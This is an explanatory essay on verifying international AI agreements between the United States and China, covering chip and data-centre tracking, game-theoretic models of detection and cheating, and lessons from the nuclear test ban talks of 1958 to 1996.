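# Verification and the Room for International AI Agreements

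## What verification means and what an AI agreement would have to check

International agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem familiar from nuclear and chemical arms control. Two rival governments may both prefer a mutual limit to an unrestricted race and still refuse to sign one, because a government that kept its word while the other secretly carried on might end up worse off than if it had never signed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives this fear as the reason states may need a way to check on each other. The paper also describes a version of it in domestic politics. By 2024, senior American legislators of both parties had opposed prominent AI safety proposals, some warning that heavy regulation would cede ground to China, and the Chinese government had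 backed away from stricter proposals of its own.

The United States and China have since agreed to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that could disrupt the AI safety discussions that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are more hopeful. They think better verification methods could widen what the two countries can cooperate on, though some of these methods are much less mature than others.

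### What a bargain could be worth

A government might want a limit on AI for several unrelated reasons, the most obvious being safety. Terrorists could acquire dangerous capabilities, or developers could lose control of a system, and the damage could spread to other countries. Competition makes both more likely, because careful developers fall behind careless ones.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that an AI arms race could use up resources that states would rather spend on something else. It could also frighten them into war. A state that sees its rival nearing a decisive lead has a reason to attack before the rival gets it. The rival, knowing this, has a reason to hold back if it can convince the other state that it is doing so. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about surprise-attack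 weapons in 1960.

The remaining benefit of verification is trade. Common rules helped civil aviation and shipping spread worldwide, and AI services may need something similar, since few hospitals or foreign ministries will share their records with a system they cannot trust. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) imagines a country buying an AI service that comes with proof that it cannot retain the buyer's data. Baker and colleagues give the example of US restrictions on selling high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affect harmless buyers as well as military ones. If the seller could check how customers used the chips, such broad restrictions might be unnecessary.

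This commercial motive does not depend on a rival's consent, so firms can start proving claims about their own systems while their governments still disagree. Some of the tools they build for customers may later help verify compliance with a treaty.

### Verification and its three jobs

Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement assess whether the others are complying. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives the standard account of verification's purpose. Verification should detect violations and deter them, since a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. It should also let compliant parties show their compliance openly and repeatedly, so that suspicion does not build up around them.

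The handbook treats complete verifiability as both unattainable and unnecessary, since even a patchy system leaves a potential violator unsure whether anyone will notice, and how soon. Verification is adequate if the parties have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. How demanding this standard is depends on the weapon and on how much the parties trust each other. Slow, occasional inspections can be enough when a violation would take ten years to matter, but not when it could bring a decisive advantage in a few months.

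Detecting a violation doesn't stop it, and a state that doesn't mind getting caught will cheat even while it is being monitored. Enforcement is what the other parties do in response, such as applying diplomatic pressure, imposing sanctions, withdrawing from the agreement or, in the extreme case, using force. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of government experts agreed that deterrence needs "clear and assured consequences".

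States can verify compliance with or without the other side's help. In unilateral verification, a government watches from outside, using satellites, intercepted communications or spies. Arms control negotiators call these capabilities national technical means. This was enough for the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, because nobody thought a country could hide a fleet under construction. In cooperative verification, the inspected state takes part, for example by declaring its sites, admitting inspectors or accepting monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues call the party trying to show its compliance the "prover" and the party judging the evidence the "verifier". Under a mutual limit, each state plays both roles.

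Both methods have drawbacks. A government that learns of a violation through a spy may keep quiet about it, since publishing the evidence could expose the spy. Inspectors often see more than they need to check compliance. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Information that proves compliance can also reveal secrets or weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

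### How developers train and run a model

What a verifier could look for depends on how developers make AI systems. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, has three main ingredients. Data are the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the code that turns the data into a working model. Compute is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run the model, and the calculations done on those chips.

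During training, the chips process the data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller scale, that shapes how the model behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. Harack and colleagues (2025) estimate that creating the largest models takes tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Modifying a published model might cost a few thousand dollars on ordinary consumer hardware, which is one reason proposals for agreements focus on the creation of the largest models. But newer "reasoning" models do much more calculation during inference, so a rule about training alone may cover less of what matters than it once did.

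Two of the three ingredients, data and algorithms, are poor targets for a treaty because they are information. A copy fits on a drive, and no state can convincingly show that it has not kept one. Algorithms are also partly in engineers' heads, and companies guard them closely. Intentions are even worse targets because a declared purpose gives a verifier nothing to examine.

Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Once sold, most chips end up together in data centres, which need a great deal of power and cooling. When the total stock is known, the more chips a state can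 account for, the smaller any secret project must be.

Records of AI chips are far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips. Its researchers looked only for large sites and relied on public sources and satellite images, so an intelligence agency should do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

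Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and doubtful for smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellites as unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding a data centre on the sea floor is feasible but demanding, and that disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier.

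The size of the smallest dangerous project therefore matters a great deal. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, more buildings, including smaller ones, could house a dangerous project, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of a control system do. Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres, as Google has done with its Gemini models, so a rule that covered only the biggest buildings would miss some training runs.

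### From counting chips to checking a rule

Even a perfect chip census would not show what the chips are used for. The same hardware can train a prohibited model or serve paying customers, and the two uses look much alike from outside. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that unilateral verification is useful for catching false declarations but is not enough on its own to verify compliance with a serious rule about AI development.

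Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a state's declared uses of compute are described accurately and comply with the rules. It also has to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. The second task is harder because a state can show an inspector a facility but has no simple way to show that no other facility exists.

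The claims can be quite narrow. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples: that certain chips run only inference, that the model in use has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification tools and would benefit from demand for them, but the examples are sound illustrations. Engineers hope to check such claims without the prover handing over the model.

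In one of the more ambitious proposals, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training to prevent superintelligence, while leaving today's AI applications in use. That exemption makes the treaty easier to accept but harder to verify. UNIDIR notes that a complete ban on a weapon is almost always easier to check than a partial limit, because under a ban the weapon's existence is itself a violation. Under this treaty the chips would stay, and inspectors would have to tell allowed work from forbidden work on the same machines.

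Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computation, but probably could after some years of serious effort. Agreements to pool resources for a common project already looked verifiable to them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if a verifier can prove a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, this does not show that the limit keeps anyone safe.

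### Four kinds of lock-in

Lock-in is a situation that the parties want to leave but either cannot leave or find harder to leave over time. In AI, the word can refer to several problems.

The AI race may itself be what game theorists call an equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing its conduct alone. If neither side can risk slowing down alone, both keep racing, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

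Equipment and habits can also lock states in. Companies are buying chips and building data centres without inspection in mind, which adds to the stock that someone would later have to refit or replace. Harack and colleagues estimate that new security features inside the chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute, even after engineers had designed them and governments had accepted them. Separate devices attached outside the chips might take only months of focused work. A military that installs AI chips beside its most sensitive hardware also makes a future inspection much harder to accept.

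A weak agreement might block a better one if governments think signing it has solved the problem and lose interest in further talks. But earlier agreements have also helped later ones. UNIDIR credits the inspection system of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles with giving negotiators a model for the larger strategic arms treaty of 1991.

In the worst case, one side would gain a permanent advantage. Harack raises the possibility that superintelligence could give the state that controls it a decisive and lasting military lead, but adds that nobody knows how likely this is. The winner would not want to leave that situation, so only the other states would be locked in. Proof of cheating would be of little use to them if it arrived after the winner had gained its lead.

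### Those who see the obstacle elsewhere

Not everyone agrees that a lack of verification is the main obstacle to agreements. Some put political will first, which government experts called "crucial" in a report published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Others point to enforcement, and doubt that anyone would punish a great power whatever the inspectors found. Still others think secrecy rules out inspection from the start. Harack and colleagues cite Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who in 2023 judged the verification of AI politically infeasible, but reply that such work had not considered techniques for checking data without revealing it.

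Others think some deals don't need inspection, because cheating would be obvious or would gain the cheater too little. Some would rather win the race than limit it, and think a treaty would help whoever is behind. Some would rely on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage any rival project that came too close to a dangerous lead, though that also requires knowing how far the rival has got.

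## How checking changes what rivals can agree to

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game theory model of the fear that a rival will sign a limit and then secretly break it. Two states each choose between complying with a limit on AI and racing. If both comply, each gets the payoff R (reward). If both race, each gets P (punishment). If only one complies, it gets S (sucker) and the one that races gets T (temptation). T is the highest payoff, followed by R, then P, then S.

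Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. A government that expects its rival to comply gets 5 by racing and 3 by complying. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by complying. Promises don't help, since each government would do best to promise to comply and then race.

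Rivals who will deal with each other again have a better chance of cooperating, because each can respond later to what the other does. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two states that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could retaliate if the other shot one down. But the owner of a destroyed satellite would soon notice the loss, whereas a secret training run might never be discovered. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for reciprocity.

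### How likely detection has to be

The game can include detection if the two states play it every year. The discount factor, d, is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so at 0.9, next year's payoff counts for nine-tenths as much. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the other side discovers a violation in the year it occurs. Once it discovers one, the deal ends and both states race every year from then on.

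A state that always complies gets R every year. Because later years count for less, the series adds up to R/(1 − d), which is 30 when R is 3 and d is 0.9. An endless race is worth P/(1 − d), or 10.

Now take a state that cheats until the other side finds out, and call the value of this plan V. The state gets T in the first year. The following year it faces either an endless race, with probability p, or the same opportunity to cheat as before:

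V = T + d[p × P/(1 − d) + (1 − p) × V]

The state has no reason to cheat as long as V is no greater than R/(1 − d). Solving for p gives the condition for compliance:

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

Here T − R is what the cheater gains each year by cheating, and R − P is what it loses each year after the deal collapses.

If the payoff from cheating, T, is 5, the yearly chance of discovery, p, has to be at least 0.11 to deter it. If T is 20, p has to be about 0.94. If T is 25, p would have to be 1.22, which is impossible, so no detection rate is high enough. Even a cheater certain to be discovered after one year would get 25, followed by a race worth 9 at today's value, for a total of 34, compared with 30 for complying. These payoffs are invented, but the pattern holds for others. The bigger the payoff from cheating, the better the checking has to be, and beyond some point better checking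 alone can't deter it.

This condition doesn't include S, because a state deciding whether to cheat doesn't consider how much its victim would lose. But if S is very low, a state that could be cheated may refuse to sign at all.

A high enough probability of detection, p, makes a deal possible but does not guarantee one. If each government expects the other to race regardless, racing is still its best choice, however good the inspectors are. Good detection adds a second equilibrium in which both comply, but the equilibrium in which both race remains, and the two states have to leave it together.

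### Breakout time and the speed of response

The incentive to cheat depends on how long a violator enjoys its gains before the other side reacts, and the year is an arbitrary unit for measuring that time. If the two states check and respond every six months, and the gains from cheating build up evenly, the otherwise hopeless case of T = 25 becomes manageable with a 60 per cent chance of discovery at each check. Patience also helps, because a government that cares more about the future loses more when a deal collapses.

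Detection probability needed at each check:

| Conditions | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly checks, d = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.94 | none is enough |
| Checks and responses every six months | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| More patient governments, d = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Yearly checks, with a 5 per cent yearly risk of a false alarm | 0.21 | none is enough | none is enough |

A slow response weakens a deal even when detection is good. With yearly checks and certain discovery, a deal can withstand any T up to 21. That limit falls to about 11.5 if the cheater keeps its gains for two years before the other side acts, and to 5.9 if it keeps them for five. A committee that spends years debating the evidence therefore weakens a deal as much as poor detection does.

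These figures assume that the response to a violation will still hurt the violator when it comes. A technology that gives a decisive lead breaks this assumption, since a state with such a lead has little to fear from a renewed race. The verifier then has to catch the violation within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to turn cheating into an advantage that the others cannot undo. If p is the yearly chance of detection, the chance of escaping detection for n years is (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the verifier needs a p of about 0.26 if breakout takes ten years, 0.78 if it takes two and 0.95 if it takes one. The required p is higher still once the response time is counted. If breakout takes three years and the response takes one, only discoveries in the first two years help.

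Experts can estimate a country's nuclear breakout time from its uranium stock and enrichment plants, and schedule inspections to match. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody has a comparable method for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers don't understand well how training compute relates to performance. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that punishing violations afterwards may come too late, and that the chips themselves should block forbidden work. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that discovering a forbidden training run after its owner has finished and copied the model gives the other side no warning, so monitoring would have to work during training.

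### The cost of false alarms

So far the verifier has never accused an innocent state. In practice a mislabelled shipment of chips, or an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use, could look like cheating. Let f be the chance each year that a false alarm ends a deal that both sides are keeping, and let p now be the chance of an alarm when one side really is cheating. The condition becomes:

p ≥ f + (1 − d + df)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

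False alarms make cheating harder to deter in two ways. They narrow the gap between how often cheaters and honest states are punished, and they shorten the deal's expected life, so a cheater has less to lose. At T = 5, a 5 per cent yearly risk of a false alarm nearly doubles the detection probability needed, from 0.11 to 0.21. At T = 20, even a verifier that catches every violation cannot deter cheating if the false-alarm risk is much above half a per cent.

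Making a detector more sensitive has limited benefit, because a lower alarm threshold catches more cheating but also leads to more accusations against honest states. Heavier penalties have a similar drawback, since a state that fears a wrongful accusation has less reason to join. A better remedy is cooperative verification that lets an accused state admit inspectors and clear its name before anyone ends the deal. This protects honest states, so the first alarm can be sensitive without being so dangerous.

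### When each side would stop if the other did

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each state would cheat if it could get away with it. States may instead be in an assurance game, or stag hunt, where R, the payoff from mutual restraint, is higher than T, the payoff from cheating while the other state restrains itself. Each state then prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. The name "stag hunt" comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who may each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts.

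With R above T, the condition for compliance holds even when p is zero, so the threat of punishment is unnecessary. Each side still needs confidence that the other is restraining itself. How much it needs depends partly on S, which made no difference to the cheater's calculation. Suppose R is 3, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. A state should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to comply. If being left behind would be a disaster, with S at −8, that threshold rises to 90 per cent, so fear alone can produce a race that neither side wants.

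Fearon doubts that this game would give two governments much trouble. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argues that if coordination were the only problem, talking would solve it. Thomas Schelling had suggested earlier that each side's fear of a surprise attack could still increase the other's, though Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell later disputed this for rational adversaries. The more practical difficulty is that a government playing the prisoner's dilemma would also claim to want mutual restraint, so unless each side knows what the other really prefers, it has to allow for cheating.

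Whether governments face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma over AI depends partly on how they judge the risk of losing control of it. Suppose a secret project is worth 20 to the cheater if it goes well and −100 if the cheater loses control of the system. At a 15 per cent risk of losing control, the expected value of cheating is 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so the government is in an assurance game. At a 5 per cent risk, the expected value is 14, and the government is back in a prisoner's dilemma, where sustaining restraint requires a yearly detection probability of 0.61. Two governments that fear the same outcome may therefore be in different games because one thinks its own engineers are more careful.

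Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote JD Vance, the American vice president, as saying he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause as well. A government could give this answer in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, proof that China had paused would be enough to make the United States pause too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would make racing more attractive.

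The shared danger also lowers P, the payoff from a race. If P drops from 1 to −5 because a race might end in catastrophe for everyone, the detection probability needed at T = 20 falls from 0.94 to 0.24, since a state has much more to lose by wrecking the deal. But the victim's threat to resume the race also becomes less believable, because the victim would share the catastrophe. If a second racer made disaster more likely, the victim might do better to stay out, and a cheater who expected this would not be deterred. Fear of losing control therefore reduces the checking needed only if the parties have some other credible response to a violation.

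A negotiator who can't tell which game the other side is playing is safer planning for the prisoner's dilemma. Checking good enough to deter a cheater will also reassure a government that is willing to comply as long as others do, provided both can accept the inspections.

### Private information and broken promises

Fearon's 1995 article is about why wars happen. War is costly, so two governments that could foresee the result would both gain by agreeing to it beforehand instead of fighting. An arms race is wasteful in the same way. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational governments still fail to reach such bargains.

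One is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had a much better idea of their army's quality than the Russians did. The Japanese could not simply announce it, because the Russians would not have believed them, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made winning harder.

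The other is the inability to commit. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. A permanent and decisive lead in AI would put states in much the same position. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of commitment failure to large and rapid shifts in power, which some people expect advanced AI to bring. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous one.

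Verification reveals private information about whether the other side is keeping the deal, and may also show roughly what equipment it has. It reveals little about determination, such as how a government would behave in a crisis or how far it would go to punish a violation. It helps with commitment only indirectly. A promise of restraint becomes believable when the other side would notice a breach and could respond before the violator gained from it. If it could not respond in time, each side would still have reason to break the deal first, even with perfect knowledge of what the other was doing.

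Verification also does not decide what the deal should say. Fearon's 1998 article separates bargaining over terms from the enforcement that follows. Cooperation theorists had argued that states which care about the future are better placed to cooperate, and the repeated game gives the same result. When d rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the detection probability needed at T = 20 falls from 0.94 to 0.09. But the longer a deal will last, the more each government gains by holding out for better terms. A limit on AI could freeze both sides at their present level or let the one that is behind catch up first, and a reliable inspection system might make them argue harder about which to choose.

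### Enough transparency, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) estimate that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet agreements that would save such money are rare. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its restraint by letting the other side inspect whatever it likes. They attribute states' refusal to do so to the transparency-security trade-off.

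Their model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. In each period B can pay a cost, k, for a secret programme that succeeds with probability λ. A notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B has opened itself to monitoring. With some of the symbols changed for simplicity, B has no reason to arm secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλW − k

where δ is the discount factor, G is the most that A can offer B as a reward for compliance, and W is what B would gain from successful arming compared with being found out and punished. The expression in square brackets is the chance that B's cheating comes to light, either because the programme succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or because it hasn't succeeded yet and A notices it anyway. There is some minimum level of τ at which the condition holds. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

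If A's satellites and spies already reach that level, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up. This may help A in a war or an arms race, since inspectors can learn where B's forces are weak and which sites to strike. Beyond some level of openness, A would rather use this knowledge than keep the deal, and B, expecting this, will refuse to open that far. This upper limit is the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum openness needed for transparency is no higher than the maximum that security allows. Often it is higher, and then no level of inspection can meet both requirements.

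Without this conflict, Coe and Vaynman find, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Even certain detection was not enough at T = 25 because, in the simple repeated game, a cheater always enjoys a full year of gains before anyone reacts. Coe and Vaynman make each period short, so a secret programme has little chance of succeeding before A discovers it. If A sees the programme the moment it starts, cheating leaves both states where they would have been without a deal, and A has lost nothing by signing. For AI, the more hopeful result therefore applies only if a verifier can see dangerous work begin. Their model also leaves out false alarms, which would make deals harder.

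The theory gives some guidance about which agreements are easiest. A treaty that lets a state keep a hundred nuclear weapons needs less intrusive monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when a hundred are allowed. A ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning existing material into bombs, because production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while bombs could be made at any of many military bases. Agreement is also easier when the inspected country has a free press and privately owned facilities, because inspectors have fewer secrets to stumble on there than in a country where the army runs the factories and the government hides the state of the economy.

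Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein, fearing for his regime, limited what inspectors could see, so American intelligence agencies couldn't tell whether Iraq had stopped or was hiding the programmes well. In 2002 they still believed the programmes were continuing, mainly because they had presumed so. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

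These conflicts account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but fear of inspection can explain only part of that spending. Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control are persuasive largely because inspections strong enough to satisfy them would reveal too much for the other side to accept. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a politician who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also complain that it reveals too much or too little.

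### Chips that serve everyone

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have studied why this conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all military technology has a civilian counterpart, so calling something "dual-use" explains little. They instead consider distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A verifier has to get closer when the two uses look alike, and getting closer exposes many other things when the technology is widely used.

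The history of rockets shows that military and civilian technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched its space rockets from large, well-known sites. The Americans could see the difference from above and stopped asking for inspections.

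Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. In their survey of 24 military technologies, states failed to agree on limits for almost everything in this "dead zone", including drones and cyber weapons. AI seems to belong there, but the survey is weaker evidence about AI chips than about drones because it leaves out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of these components would also fall in the dead zone and that no treaty limits them, but that states have had little to gain from limiting them. If governments came to see large training runs as dangerous in themselves, they would have more to gain from limiting AI chips.

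Daley places AI compute between missile silos and biotechnology, because a large training cluster is a visible installation but may also be used for secret government work. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its research. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some AI agreements, particularly those covering sensitive government uses.

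Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make agreement harder as well as easier. AI tools that find a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also extract other secrets from that data, even years after it was collected. A state that fears this will hand over less. The remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the deal a reason to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. This argument is theoretical, and there is some historical evidence against it. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of checking missiles with widening the options for arms control late in the Cold War. Still, the argument suggests that a method should be judged by how much else it reveals as well as by how much it detects. Tools that confirm a single fact about a computation and disclose nothing else would weaken this trade-off, but Daley considers them unproven for verifying a hostile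 state's compliance with a whole treaty.

Simpler plans face the same trade-off. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China don't need futuristic devices because they could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. That might well meet the transparency requirement for those companies, although the auditors would not see a secret government project elsewhere. But the security requirement tends to rule out comprehensive access. Whether the plan could work would depend on whom the auditors answered to, what they could take away with them, and how much military work the companies did.

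### What verification can't supply

States need some way of checking on each other if one of them could gain by cheating in secret and the others would not otherwise notice. They don't always need inspectors, as the naval treaties showed, and in a true assurance game a modest amount of evidence may be enough. Inspection becomes necessary when the temptation to cheat is large and states can't use satellites and spies to tell allowed activity from forbidden activity, which is likely to be the case for rules about what happens inside a data centre.

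Good checking is enough to make an agreement possible only if both governments prefer the limit to a race, they have settled on its terms, and the victim of a violation is able and willing to respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Under those conditions, the remaining obstacle is uncertainty about compliance, and checking can reduce it enough for both sides to accept and keep a deal they would otherwise find too risky.

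In other cases, better verification won't produce an agreement because one side doesn't want a limit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests asking why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce the result. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, believes that the United States wants stability and its rivals want to overturn it. In terms of the game, a state that expects to win a race, or to gain from disorder, has a P higher than its R.

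Fearon would be slower to rule out a deal. Fighting always destroys something that an agreement would save, so he thinks scholars too readily assume that rational states can reach a point where no agreement would suit both. A state that expected to win the AI race might still accept a limit in return for a large enough share of the benefits. But the payments would have to continue for years, and the other side would have to believe that the stronger state would not take them and then pull ahead anyway. This is another commitment problem, and counting chips would not solve it.

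Daley sees more hope for a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other confirm them, with no cap on what either could build. Each would give up surprise in exchange for some warning. He thinks this is most plausible while neither government can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A government sure of a lasting lead would have little reason to let the other check its training runs, so the chance of even this deal could disappear while verification tools were still improving.

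## Nuclear test bans, 1958 to 1996

Governments negotiated over banning nuclear tests, with long gaps, from 1958 to 1996. Their ability to detect tests improved enormously in that time, so the talks give a good indication of how much verification can widen an agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept the right to test underground, where violations were hardest to identify. A treaty finished in 1996 would ban underground tests too, but it is still not in force.

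Fear of radioactive fallout led to the test ban talks. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Both superpowers came to see a need for talks, but they disagreed about what should come first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviet Union at first wanted to stop testing before anyone set up controls, because it thought inspections without a prior commitment to stop would help American spies. The United States wanted the controls first, because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

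### The Conference of Experts

In July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to determine whether they could detect violations of a test ban. They soon agreed about most kinds of test. An explosion in the air produces pressure waves, a radio signal and radioactive debris, and the sound of even a small explosion in the ocean can travel 10,000 kilometres. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so only seismic waves escape, and earthquakes produce those as well.

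Detecting an underground test was therefore easier than identifying it. Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, told American officials in 1958 that their existing system would almost certainly detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

The experts hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground should first sink at some stations. The Western scientists wanted five stations to receive a clear signal from each event. They would not rely on the Soviet Union's own stations, where switching a few wires could make an explosion look like an earthquake.

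The difficulty of identifying underground tests determined the size of the whole network. Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA later declassified, that the Western side wanted about 650 stations to identify explosions as small as one kiloton, while the Soviet side proposed 100. They compromised on 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest on site. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, written at the time, put the search area at forty to eighty square miles per event. Inspectors would look for fresh tunnels and equipment, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

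The scientists based all this on one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. They also left open whether the Soviet Union could veto an inspection.

### Research that made a ban look harder

The three powers began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958 and soon stopped testing while they talked. Results from Hardtack II, a test series American scientists had just finished, suggested that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the right number was about zero.

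Part of the mistake lay in how the Americans converted a seismic signal into the size of a bomb. They used roughly this formula, where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the explosive yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

A magnitude of 4.75 then means about 19 kilotons. A formula fitted to later tests in Nevada, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, gives about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the rock carries seismic waves better, and the formula m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y gives only 2.5. By that formula, a five-kiloton Soviet test would have had a magnitude of nearly 5.0, not the 4.4 that the Americans expected. Earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 are much rarer, so better data would have removed hundreds of the false alarms that the Americans were preparing for.

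They also worried about deliberate evasion. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. A government panel put the likely reduction at about tenfold. Soviet negotiators were outraged that a country supposedly serious about a treaty was studying how to cheat on it. Such cavities proved hard to make. In 1962 American scientists planned one for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig.

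In early 1960 the two sides nevertheless came close to a deal that depended less on identifying small explosions. The deal would have banned all tests above ground and all underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and suspended smaller underground tests while the two sides did joint research. They still disagreed about how many inspections to allow and how long the suspension should last. In May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have settled these points collapsed.

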